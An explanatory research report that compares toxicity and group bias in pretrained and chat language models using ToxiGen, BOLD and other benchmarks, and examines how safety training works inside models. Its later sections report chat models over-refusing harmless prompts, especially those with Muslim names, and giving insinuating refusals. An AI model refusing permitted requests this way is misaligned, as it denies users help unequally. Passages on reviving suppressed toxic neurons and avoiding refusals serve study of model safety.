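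ChatGPT's highest rate was 0.66%, for LGBTQ people, followed by 0.47% for women and 0.46% for Chinese people. Its rate for Mexicans was 0.22%. The groups rank very differently in the pretrained models, but ChatGPT's rates are so low that a few outputs could change its ranking.

The two instruct models are more informative about gaps between groups because they still produced plenty of toxic text. Further training lowered MPT's overall rate from 22.32% to 16.33%, but the effect varied greatly by group. The rate for Muslims fell by half, from 23.54% to 11.31%, and the rate for women fell by nearly half. The rate for Latinos fell by only 3 points, and the rate for Asians rose slightly. As a result, the gap between the highest and lowest group rates grew from 18.2 to 19.1 points. In Falcon, the overall rate and the gap both fell by about half.

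A lower overall toxicity rate can therefore come with a larger gap between groups. In Llama 2-Chat the gap had to shrink because the classifier labeled almost none of the model's responses to these prompts as toxic. These near-zero rates don't establish whether toxicity would be similar across groups for prompts that did elicit toxic text, or which part of the training caused the drop.

Meta also compared sentiment across groups, and these scores did not collapse after chat training. It had the models continue BOLD's sentence openings, then scored the prompt and output together with VADER, which uses a dictionary of positive and negative words to rate a text from −1 to 1. For the 7B model, the averages for the four racial groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 before chat training and from 0.40 to 0.55 afterwards. All four rose, but the gap between the highest and lowest hardly changed. For the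 70B model, the gap fell by about half, from 0.24 to 0.11.

The group order is also very different in this second test. Hispanic and Latino Americans had the most positive average of the four racial groups in every pretrained Llama 2 model, although the same models had some of their highest toxicity rates on ToxiGen's prompts about Latinos. Llama 2 70B wrote more positively about actresses than about actors (0.44 against 0.28), but its toxicity rate for women was the second highest of all 13 groups. These results are compatible because sentiment and toxicity are different properties, and a model continues the opening of a Wikipedia article about a successful actress differently from a sneer about women. But they rule out a general claim that Llama 2 "writes worse about Latinos", because the result depends on the text the model is given to continue.

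### Different prompts, different rankings

Meta's two tests differ in both prompts and scoring, so comparing them can't show whether the prompts or the scoring changed the order. Esiobu and colleagues come closer to separating these effects. They compared 16 models from five families, none of which had gone through preference training. They used ToxiGen's classifier with three sets of prompts: a revised ToxiGen, BOLD, and AdvPromptSet, their collection of sentences from online discussions and Wikipedia. They also ran the templates by Sheng and colleagues, using a classifier for negative regard, meaning a lack of respect for the person described.

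The table counts how often each group had the highest rate. There are 17 runs because one model, Llama 1 7B, ran with two sampling settings.

| Prompts | Highest rate among all groups | Highest rate among racial and ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Mexicans 8, Latinos 8, people with mental disabilities 1 | Latinos 17 |
| AdvPromptSet | Muslims 9, Jewish people 3, people with other disabilities 3, white people 1, people with other sexual orientations 1 | White people 16, Latinos 1 |
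| BOLD | Christianity 5, right-wing politics 4, Islam 3, four other beliefs 5 | Hispanic and Latino Americans 8, African Americans 7, Asian Americans 2 |
| Regard templates | Gay people 17 | Black people 16, white people 1 |

The ToxiGen results match Meta's, with the highest rate for Mexicans or Latinos in 16 of 17 runs. On AdvPromptSet, with the same models and classifier, the highest rate among racial groups is nearly always for white people. For OPT-175B, one of the two largest models in the comparison, the 95% interval is 31.5–40.2% for Latinos on ToxiGen and 36.7–37.8% for white people on AdvPromptSet. Any statement about which group has the highest rate for OPT-175B therefore needs to specify the prompt set.

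The mix of prompts may explain part of the result for white people, since hostile sentences are more common among AdvPromptSet's prompts about white men than among those about Black or Asian women. On BOLD, the problem is that overall toxicity rates are so low, between about 0.2% and 1.2%, that the group with the highest rate changes from model to model. For GPT2-XL, that group is Islam, with an interval from 0.9% to 11.1%.

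Models also show some agreement outside ToxiGen. Esiobu and colleagues put hundreds of group terms into the regard templates and, for one model from each of five families, listed the five racial and ethnic terms with the most negative regard and the five with the least. Every model had a Hispanic or Latino term among the most negative five and an Asian or Pacific Islander term among the least negative five. The term with the most negative regard was "Black" for two models, "Latino" for two and "white" for one. Although these results concern regard rather than toxicity, they support the idea that pretrained models have learned negative associations with Latinos that are not just a product of ToxiGen's prompts.

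The rates are no more stable than the ranking. Meta reports an overall rate of 23.00% for Llama 1 7B on the filtered ToxiGen, while Esiobu and colleagues found 14.74% and 15.04% with their two sampling settings. Both teams used a revised ToxiGen and a classifier from the same project. Sampling may explain some of the difference, since Meta used a temperature of 0.1 and Esiobu and colleagues used 0.7 and 1.0. But the overall rates from their two settings differed by only 0.3 points, although the group with the highest rate changed from Mexicans to Latinos. The difference of about eight points between the papers is larger than many of the gaps between groups in Meta's table, so rates from two papers are not comparable just because the tests share a name.

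Human readers can also see less change than a classifier does. Esiobu and colleagues tried to make GPT2-XL less toxic by lowering the probability of words that it would favor if told to write rudely. According to the classifier, this cut the toxicity rate on ToxiGen from 11.9% to 6.3%. Latinos remained the group with the highest rate, but the interval for that rate fell from 17–24% to 9–15%. But when crowdworkers read at least 500 outputs of each version, they found rude, disrespectful or offensive language in 20% of outputs before the change and 19% after. The classifier's rate may have fallen more because the model used wording that the classifier misses than because it wrote less offensive text.

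Esiobu and colleagues also condense the group results into a bias score, the percentage of groups whose toxicity rate is not clearly below the model's overall average. On ToxiGen, GPT2-XL scores 71% and OPT-175B scores 57%, although OPT-175B's toxicity rate is nearly twice as high. The score does not measure the size of the gaps between groups. A model with the same rate for every group would score close to 100%, because no group would be clearly below the average. A model much more toxic about one small group than about all the others could score close to zero.

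### Chat models after Llama 2

Later tests of chat models do not reproduce the ranking from ToxiGen's tests of pretrained models. In 2024, researchers at Microsoft gave newer chat models several ToxiGen statements about one group and had them continue the list. An ideal model would stop if the statements were toxic and continue if they were neutral. A version of GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (highly toxic). The researchers ran the test three times on 1,550 samples covering 16 groups.

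Most models had an average below 1.5, but some exceeded 1.5 for particular groups: Gemini 1.5 Pro for bisexual people, Llama 3.1 405B for Black people, and Llama 3.1 70B for Black and Asian people. The Claude models, GPT-4o and the older Llama 3 70B had low scores for every group. Mistral Large and the version of GPT-4 that did the rating had higher averages overall. Their scores were often highest for the same groups, but Mistral Large also had high scores for Asian and Jewish people, while GPT-4 did not.

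Asians had one of the lower rates in nearly all the pretrained models in Meta's table, but here they are among the worst-scoring groups for two chat models. Mexicans and Latinos do not stand out. Results from the two tests can't be converted into each other. An average of 1.5 could mean that half the answers score 1 and half score 2, or that seven in eight are harmless and the eighth is as toxic as possible. Two models with these distributions would have very different toxicity rates.

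In 2024, the developers of Aya, a multilingual chat model, wrote 28 neutral sentence openings about identity groups, such as "All Black women are", and sampled 800 outputs for each. They scored the outputs with Perspective API rather than using ToxiGen or a rating scale. They also translated the openings into six other languages. In those languages, Aya's worst outputs were on average less toxic than those of mT0x, the earlier model they used as a baseline. This was not true in English, where the breakdown by race shows higher average and maximum scores for Aya than for mT0x for Asian people, white men and Indian men. The comparison shows which groups Aya is worse for than mT0x, but it does not rank the groups within Aya, so it can neither confirm nor refute Meta's ranking.

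More recent results make Llama 2-Chat's zeros look like an exception. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which proposes a way for models to detoxify their own output, stress-tests four instruction-tuned models with ToxiGen prompts. The share of toxic outputs was 39.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 38.3% for Llama 3 8B, 37.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and 33.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. All four rates are higher than the overall rate of any pretrained Llama 2 model in Meta's test.

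Meta's newer chat models are not necessarily much more toxic than its old ones, since a more hostile selection of prompts, a different classifier or a request to continue the text could each raise the rate considerably. But the results do show that chat models don't always have rates near zero on ToxiGen prompts. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with another set of prompts. The pretrained Mistral 7B had a toxicity probability above 98% on toxic prompts, and the instruct version was less toxic but still gave some toxic answers.

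Giving a chat model a persona, an instruction to write as a certain character, can also make differences between groups visible again. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) tested four Chinese models with personas such as "a nasty person". Toxicity scores were higher for terms about identity and physical appearance than for terms about education or social class. With one template, DeepSeek's score for physical appearance was close to 0.45. The size of the differences and the highest-scoring categories varied between models.

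Some of the effect for appearance could come from the terms themselves. In the tests by Esiobu and colleagues, "hideous" drew the most negative regard of all the words for body type in 13 of 17 runs. Because the word is itself negative, this is little evidence of prejudice against a group. Giving the model a persona also makes the test less like ordinary use. The results show what the model can be led to write about each group, which matters more to a developer worried about deliberate misuse than to someone who wants to know what a typical user sees.

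### What developers report

Some developers still use ToxiGen. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, the report on the Indian model PARAM-1, describes a test in 2025 with ToxiGen's prompts and classifier, run with a toolkit from the open-model project LLM360. The stated measures are an overall toxicity rate and "identity-based abuse". One reason given for using ToxiGen is that it allows direct comparison with earlier results, such as Llama 2's, but the two results for Llama 1 7B show that such comparisons are fragile. PARAM-1's developers also gave the model some prompts without examples and others after a few examples, a setting that also has to match for results to be comparable.

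In 2023 Meta questioned relying on such tests for chat models, because developers had originally built most of them for pretrained models and single prompts can't show how a chat model behaves over a long conversation. For Llama 2-Chat it therefore added about 2,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe answers, and had three people judge each answer. The 34B model broke the safety rules in roughly 4% of cases, compared with a toxicity rate of 0.02% on ToxiGen. Such prompts can find harm that ToxiGen misses. However, Meta split the results by type of risk, such as crime, hate or unqualified advice, and not by demographic group, so they don't show who the harm falls on.

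Comparisons between groups have moved toward other measures. Microsoft researchers used a language model's ratings instead of a toxicity classifier. The 2026 audit *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compares how often chat models refuse or comply with prompts about different groups.

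## Why chat models score lower than pretrained models

A pretrained model tends to continue a hostile statement with more hostility because pretraining rewards it for predicting what people actually wrote. Someone who writes a contemptuous sentence about immigrants on a forum usually follows it with more contempt, so a model that predicts well will give another insult a high probability.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the toxicity of outputs follows the toxicity of prompts. The study used the first halves of web documents in 17 languages as prompts and tested 62 models, with ten outputs per prompt. The correlation between the toxicity scores of prompt and output, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.65 in pretrained models, 0.44 in models with instruction tuning and 0.49 in models with preference training. Further training therefore weakens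 the link between toxic prompts and toxic outputs but does not remove it.

### What developers change

*Llama 2* describes several training steps that can weaken this link. In the first, annotators wrote prompts that they expected to provoke a harmful answer, then wrote the safe answer that the model should give instead. Meta told them to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible. Training on these examples works much like pretraining, but it makes a calm explanation the likely text after a provocative prompt. Meta moved on after collecting only a few thousand examples, because the model was soon writing safe answers that were often more detailed than the annotators' own.

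Meta then used preference training with a safety reward. Annotators wrote more provocative prompts, compared several of the model's answers to each and chose the safest. Meta trained a separate reward model to predict these choices, then trained the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Unlike example answers, which only teach the model what to write, preference training also makes the bad answers that the model produces less likely.

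To test how much the safety data mattered, Meta trained six versions of the model, each on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and anywhere from none to all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers disappeared. Testing these six models on ToxiGen would have been a good way to find out whether safety training causes the near-zero rates there. Instead, Meta scored their safety with its own reward model, which it also uses to train its chat models to score well.

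Context distillation trains a model to answer as if it had been given an instruction. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a provocative prompt and saved the model's answer. It then trained the model to give this answer to the same prompt without the sentence. The added sentence sometimes made a good answer vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only when the reward model scored it higher than the answer given without the sentence.

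A developer can also put such an instruction in a system prompt, which the model receives before every conversation. This requires no training, but its effect can be modest. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave instruction-tuned models about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The expected toxicity score was 17.72% with a neutral system prompt and 13.46% with one that prohibited toxic text.

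Companies may also run separate filters on a chat service's inputs and outputs. Such filters could partly explain a low rate of toxic text from a service such as ChatGPT, but not from a downloaded model such as Llama 2-Chat.

### Instruction tuning or safety training?

Instruction tuning might lower toxicity even if nobody designs it to, because most example answers are polite and a model that learns to imitate them will write more politely. Meta's test offers a first hint of how much of the drop this explains. For prompts about Mexicans, the share of toxic outputs fell from 33.55% to 28.76% for MPT 7B and from 18.30% to 9.15% for Falcon 7B after instruction tuning. It fell from 31.15% to zero for Llama 2 7B, which had both instruction tuning and extensive safety training.

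These figures suggest that safety training accounts for most of the difference, but they don't come from a controlled comparison. Three organizations trained the pretrained models on different data, and the finished models answer in different styles. In a separate test, Meta found that Falcon's answers were typically only one or two sentences long, which left less room for unsafe content but made them less helpful. Instruction tuning can also include safety material, since a general collection of example answers may contain refusals and corrections of prejudiced questions.

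A controlled comparison would add one training step at a time to a single model. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an open model of that name, comes close to this for the last step, preference training. Its developers instruction-tuned OLMo 7B, then trained the resulting model on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference judgements. The toxicity rate on ToxiGen fell from 14.4% after instruction tuning to 1.7% after preference training. Both versions come from the same pretrained model and instruction data, so preference training is the obvious explanation for the difference.

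Jain and colleagues found that the average toxicity scores of models with instruction tuning and models with preference training differed by only 0.02 standard deviations. Pretrained models had an average score of 0.281, about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the other two types.

The two studies made different comparisons. OLMo's developers followed one model through its training, while Jain and colleagues averaged over many models that differ in size, data and developer. Those differences could hide an effect of preference training within each model. Jain and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of models trained on the same data with different preference-training algorithms. They found that the choice of algorithm hardly affected toxicity at any of three model sizes, and they suggest that the preference data may matter more.

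### From continuing a text to answering a message

A chat model also has a different task, which is to reply to the prompt rather than continue it. Software normally wraps the prompt in a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends, and the model then generates a reply. Given "My new neighbours are from Mexico, and", a pretrained model continues the sentence, while a chat model might generate "Your message seems to have been cut off. What did you want to say?" This reply counts as non-toxic, but it doesn't show what the model would have written about the neighbours.

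The format of the reply can also affect the toxicity rate. Jain and colleagues suspect that bloomz-560m, a small model that was among the least toxic they tested, scored well because its outputs were short and poor. They averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A longer answer gives a model more opportunities to write something offensive, but it could also dilute a single insult with many polite sentences. Researchers often handle output length differently for pretrained and chat models. OLMo's developers gave pretrained models the ToxiGen prompts unchanged and stopped their output at the first new line, a rule that would cut off most chat answers after one paragraph.

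The most direct way to separate the effect of format from that of training is to run the same chat model with and without its template. If the rate stays low when the model receives the bare text, the template can't be the main cause. The reverse test is to give a pretrained model a few examples of polite conversation, then present the hostile statement as the next message. If its rate falls sharply, much of the drop can occur without further training. None of the comparisons described here includes either test. Zhang and colleagues and Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, whose results appear below, also don't report whether they used a template, which could change their results considerably.

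Some existing experiments hold part of the task constant. Microsoft's test of 2024 asked chat models to continue a list of ToxiGen statements, and most of them still had low average scores. These models can't have scored low merely because they took the statements for messages, since the request told them what to do. (They could still have scored low by refusing.)

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compared four pretrained models with the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions or chat. They used 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 random ones from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 chosen for severe toxicity, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion. The toxicity rate fell after tuning in all four pairs, from 6.6% to 0.6% for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Shorter answers are unlikely to explain the drop,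 because the study limited every output to 50 tokens, which removed most of the difference in length.

Refusals don't fully explain Gemma 2 2B's low toxicity rate either. Hawkins and colleagues also tested a version that a volunteer had altered to refuse less, and its rate was 0.8%, barely higher than before. A version of Llama 2-Chat 7B with a similar purpose reached 10.0%, compared with 6.3% for Meta's own chat model. The volunteers may have used quite different data, so the two results don't establish how much refusals matter in general.

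The strongest evidence that training can lower toxicity without changing the task comes from experiments in which the trained model still continues text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (discussed below in the account of internal mechanisms) gave GPT-2 preference training without turning it into a chat model. Its average toxicity score on the same prompts fell by more than half. Some of the drop in a typical chat model therefore very probably comes from the training itself, though this result doesn't show how much comes from the new task.

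### The drop depends on the prompts

Llama 2-Chat 7B had no toxic outputs on ToxiGen in Meta's test, but 6.3% of its outputs were toxic in the test by Hawkins and colleagues, compared with 9.2% for its pretrained version. Most of the prompts in the Hawkins test are unfinished sentences from the web, and many contain swear words, which are rare in ToxiGen's statements. The two tests also used different classifiers. On the 100 prompts about gender in the Hawkins test, the chat model had a higher rate than the pretrained model, 15% against 7%. With so few prompts, a difference of eight outputs could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that chat training lowers toxicity for every topic.

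Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence on prompts in two pairs. The table gives what they call toxicity probability. They define it as an average score over outputs, although, as noted earlier, some of the values are too high for that:

| Model | Toxic prompts, pretrained | Toxic prompts, instruct | Non-toxic prompts, pretrained | Non-toxic prompts, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 62.79% | 20.33% | 2.58% |
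| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 79.26% | 21.67% | 4.67% |

On non-toxic prompts, the instruct versions' toxicity probabilities were about one-eighth to one-fifth of those of the pretrained versions. On toxic prompts, they were 36 percentage points lower for Llama 3.1 (about two-thirds of the pretrained level) and 20 points lower for Mistral (about four-fifths). These percentages are not comparable with the toxicity rates that Hawkins and colleagues report, because it is unclear what the measure counts.

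In one of the toxic outputs that Zhang and colleagues quote, the model finishes the insult in the prompt and then declines to engage with such language. The classifier counts the output as toxic, although a developer would want the refusal in its second half. The example also shows that a tuned model can continue a text and answer it in the same output.

### What preference training changes inside a model

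A model with a low toxicity rate may have lost the ability to write toxic text, or it may just use that ability less. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated this question by examining the internals of GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model with 24 layers.

Each layer contains 4,096 units called neurons. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its value vector, to the model's internal state. For neurons with activations $m_i$ and value vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$, the total that the layer's neurons add is

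$$\sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

Some value vectors make particular words more likely. To find those related to toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal state. It was right 94% of the time. They picked the 128 value vectors that were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these promoted insults or swear words, and subtracting just one from the model's final internal state reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

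Next, they applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. The training data were 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one toxic and one not. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

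Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives those of a frozen copy of the original. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model has to stay to the original. The loss falls when the non-toxic continuation becomes more likely relative to the toxic one.

On 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, had hardly changed, and the toxic value vectors were almost identical to before. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the model's internal state, after which the toxic neurons were less active.

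For example, given the start of a sentence about a woman who is "full of" something, the original model's most likely next word was a swear word. After DPO, that word ranked third, behind "it" and "herself". It will therefore still appear sometimes if a researcher samples at random, but not if they always take the most likely word.

Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect of the training without new data, by selecting seven of the toxic neurons and multiplying by ten the weights that determine when they activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the general quality of the text did not get worse. DPO had therefore suppressed the toxic behavior in this model without removing what produces it.

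Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect. They studied GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. In each pretrained model, they set each of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to its average activity after DPO and left all other neurons unchanged. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama 3.1.

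The rest of the effect came from small shifts in nearly all neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them pushed the model's internal state less toward toxicity than before, while the others pushed it more, and the net reduction was the difference between these effects. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether their value vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative before DPO. Setting the activity of all four groups to post-DPO levels reduced toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and about 85% as much in Llama 3.1 and 94% as much in Gemma 2.

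These results change the explanation of how suppression works, but they still suggest suppression, because the value vectors in all four models were nearly the same before and after training. The training may be harder to reverse in the newer models than in GPT-2 because no small set of their neurons accounts for most of its effect.

*MetaSteer* (2026), which proposes a method for steering models, describes DPO more simply, as roughly adding the same fixed direction to the model's internal state for every prompt. This description is approximate, and for longer texts it is exact only at the first word where the preferred and rejected continuations differ. But it suggests how a model with a very low toxicity rate could keep a gap between groups. Adding the same direction away from toxicity for every prompt would lower the rate for every group without changing the associations that made it higher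 for some.

The evidence is limited because both teams trained fairly small models on pairs made specifically to reduce toxicity, and the trained models still averaged scores of around 0.2 on very hostile prompts. Llama 2-Chat went through a longer process with far more varied data, which may have changed it more deeply. However, Meta intended the model to keep its knowledge of toxic language. It left toxic text in the pretraining data partly because it expected the model would then need fewer safety examples later.

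### How later training raises the rate again

If a chat model can still write toxic text, further training might accidentally bring that behavior back. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary requests and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They trained six tuned models on it for one pass through the data, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The table gives the toxicity rate at each stage. Microsoft has not released pretrained versions of the Phi models.

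| Model | Pretrained | Tuned by its developer | After training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The rate rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in every model except Llama 2. Hawkins and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lose the effects of its safety training, in which case its rate should return to that of the pretrained version. Or it may learn the patterns in the new data, in which case different models trained on the same data should have similar rates.

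The figures fit the second explanation somewhat better. The rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before training on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards. Llama 2 had the highest rate of the four pretrained models but the lowest after training on Dolly, and Gemma 2B's rate rose well above its pretrained level, which forgetting alone would not predict. Six models and one dataset are too few to settle the question, and both processes could contribute.

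Training for reasoning can also increase toxicity. Kini and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with versions trained to work through problems step by step. The expected toxicity score was 41.93% for models trained on written examples of reasoning, compared with 17.72% for the instruction-tuned models. A system prompt prohibiting toxic text lowered the 41.93% score only to 40.89%. The score was 31.37% for models trained with reinforcement learning and 20.28% for models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model.

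The models trained on written examples also refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics and answered almost no factual questions correctly, so their toxicity may be a result of poor training rather than a typical effect of reasoning. The comparison covers only models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and none from developers who include safety training when they teach a model to reason.

None of these experiments shows whether the old gaps between groups return along with the toxicity. Hawkins and colleagues report separate rates for topics such as race and religion, but not for particular groups, and each topic has only 100 prompts. After training on Dolly, the rate for Phi-3 mini rose from 5% to 15% on prompts about gender and from 2% to 4% on prompts about age, which could reflect a real difference or just the small samples. A better test would give a chat model the same harmless training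 and run it on ToxiGen's 13 groups, with enough prompts for each. If the groups with the highest rates were the same as in the pretrained model, that would be good evidence that safety training had hidden the gap without removing it.

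## Refusals and harms that a low toxicity rate does not show

A chat model can have a toxicity rate of zero for every group and still treat the groups differently. A refusal counts as non-toxic, so a model that politely answers questions about Christians but refuses the same questions about Muslims scores zero for both. A stereotype that contains no insult may also count as non-toxic.

Researchers therefore measure two other rates. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of hostile prompts to which it responds with harmful content. For prompts about group $g$:

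$$\text{ORR}_g = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign prompt about } g)$$

$$\text{HCR}_g = P(\text{harmful output} \mid \text{hostile prompt about } g)$$

Equal toxicity rates and equal overall refusal rates can hide a difference in how often a model refuses benign prompts about each group. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic. It refuses 50% of hostile prompts and 10% of benign prompts about group A, and 30% of both kinds about group B. If half of each group's prompts are hostile, both groups have a toxicity rate of zero and an overall refusal rate of 30%, but the model refuses benign prompts about group B three times as often as those about group A.

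### Refusals of harmless prompts

Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested whether Llama 2-Chat's near-zero toxicity rates on ToxiGen meant that the dataset's stereotypes no longer affected it. They identified the stereotype in each of the hostile examples behind the dataset and wrote a harmless sentence opening that might evoke it. A remark about Arabs and terrorism, for example, became "[name] got into the plane to". Each prompt combines one of 32 openings with one of 56 names that people associate with a group, such as Mohammed, DeAngelo or John, but never mentions the group itself. This gives 1,792 prompts, with the same openings for every group. The method can't test disability or sexual orientation, because names don't reveal them.

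Three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and the older pretrained model Llama 1 7B each completed every prompt three times. The researchers labeled all 21,504 outputs by hand. Two people read each output, and a third settled disagreements.

| Model | Answer | Refusal | Harmful refusal | Harmful answer | Partial answer | Failure to understand the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 91% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
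| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 74% | 19% | 3% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 75% | 17% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 55% | 35% | 9% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

In a harmful refusal, the model's reason for declining insinuates something about the people in the prompt. When the prompt said that Mohammed had just signed up their kids to do something, the 70B model declined to suggest activities that might promote violence, but when the name was John, it wrote that the kids went to an art class. The 70B model gave harmful refusals more often (9%) than Llama 1 gave harmful answers (6%). Yet when Chehbouni and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier that Meta had used and ran it on the outputs, it classified none of them as toxic. The refusals are courteous, and many mention respect and inclusion.

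The refusal rates for Muslim names were 22%, 27% and 40% in the 7B, 13B and 70B models, compared with 2%, 4% and 26% for white American names. Because the sentences were identical, the names must account for the difference. The size of that difference is less certain, because the openings come from stereotypes about particular groups. Six of the listed stereotypes are about Muslims and only two are about Black people, so the test had more chances to provoke a refusal for a Muslim name. The rates also varied within groups. Mohammed, Khadija and Fatima led to more refusals than Jafar and Shaheen, so a different choice of Muslim names would have produced a different rate.

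Meta itself had noticed over-refusal when it varied the amount of safety data in Llama 2-Chat's training. On ordinary requests, false refusals stayed rare, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. On 210 borderline prompts, harmless requests that contain alarming words (one asks for a recipe for "Christmas Crack"), they rose from 15% to 27% as Meta added safety data. Meta did not break these figures down by group, but they may explain why Chehbouni's harmless sentences led to so many refusals, if a name such as Mohammed can have the same effect as a word such as "bomb".

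The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on what researchers count as a refusal. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had Google's Gemma 3 12B complete BOLD prompts for users who stated their own race or nationality, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Saying "Black" raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with saying "White". But of the 1,743 responses they counted as refusals, only 38 declined outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The white user got the most outright refusals, 15 of the 38, so counting only those would have reversed the result. Alibaba's Qwen 3, the other model they tested, never refused.

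Haq and Saldías also conclude that users can avoid refusals by writing in a dialect instead of stating their race, but most of the drop apparently came from leaving out the user's biography. Gemma evaded 630 prompts in standard English from a user who said he was Black, 95 in standard English without a biography, and 116 with instructions in African American English, which also had no biography.

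### Over-refusal and harmful compliance across 22 models

In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, published in May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas measured both rates in chat models with publicly available weights. Their text counts 21 models, but their tables list 22. They used four sets of prompts:

- ToxiGen, with 250,951 statements, about half of them labeled hostile
- BOLD, with 7,201 prompts, all treated as benign
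- OR-Bench, with 80,359 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 655 harmful prompts
- XSTest, with 250 safe prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe ones

Each model received the prompts in its own chat template, if it had one, and always generated the most likely next token. Two language-model judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, labeled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. A response that corrects a harmful premise counts as safe compliance. The rates below use the Llama judge's labels.

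On ToxiGen, harmful compliance was below 1% in 19 of the 22 models, while over-refusal ranged from 0.64% to 50.04%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B would look almost identical in a toxicity test, with harmful compliance of 0.05% and 0.01%. But Llama refused 17.08% of the benign statements and Qwen only 3.32%.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance, all groups | Mental disability | Physical disability | Group with the highest rate |
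|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 50.04% | 4.22% | 8.99% | 3.95% | Mental disability, 8.99% |
| Silma 9B | 5.89% | 2.75% | 3.14% | 2.47% | Women, 3.65% |
| Jais 7B | 31.44% | 2.38% | 2.52% | 2.08% | Women, 3.80% |
| Teuken 7B | 32.28% | 0.72% | 0.83% | 0.48% | Latinos, 1.04% |
| Rakuten 7B | 13.06% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.34% | Latinos, 0.77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.93% | 0.22% | 0.05% | 0.08% | Jewish people, 0.59% |
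| Baichuan 2 7B | 23.12% | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.14% | Jewish people, 0.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.61% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.07% | Women, 0.20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.08% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.00% | Asians, 0.14% |

Al Hasan and Biswas report that over-refusal and harmful compliance are almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032), and call this their most fundamental result. If it holds, a model's refusal rate on benign prompts does not predict how often it complies with harmful ones.

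The published rates support the weaker claim that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. The clearest example is Airavata, an Indian model that refused 40.70% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. The correlation of −0.032 fits the OR-Bench results but depends heavily on this model. Without Airavata, the correlation is about −0.4, so models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to comply less with harmful ones. On ToxiGen, the correlation is about +0.7 with Airavata and +0.4 without it. The relationship therefore changes with the prompts, and none of these figures is precise because there are so few models.

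#### Which groups the refusals affect

Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of benign ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% overall. In an example quoted in the audit, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a statement by someone who is proud to be Jewish because the response might seem discriminatory.

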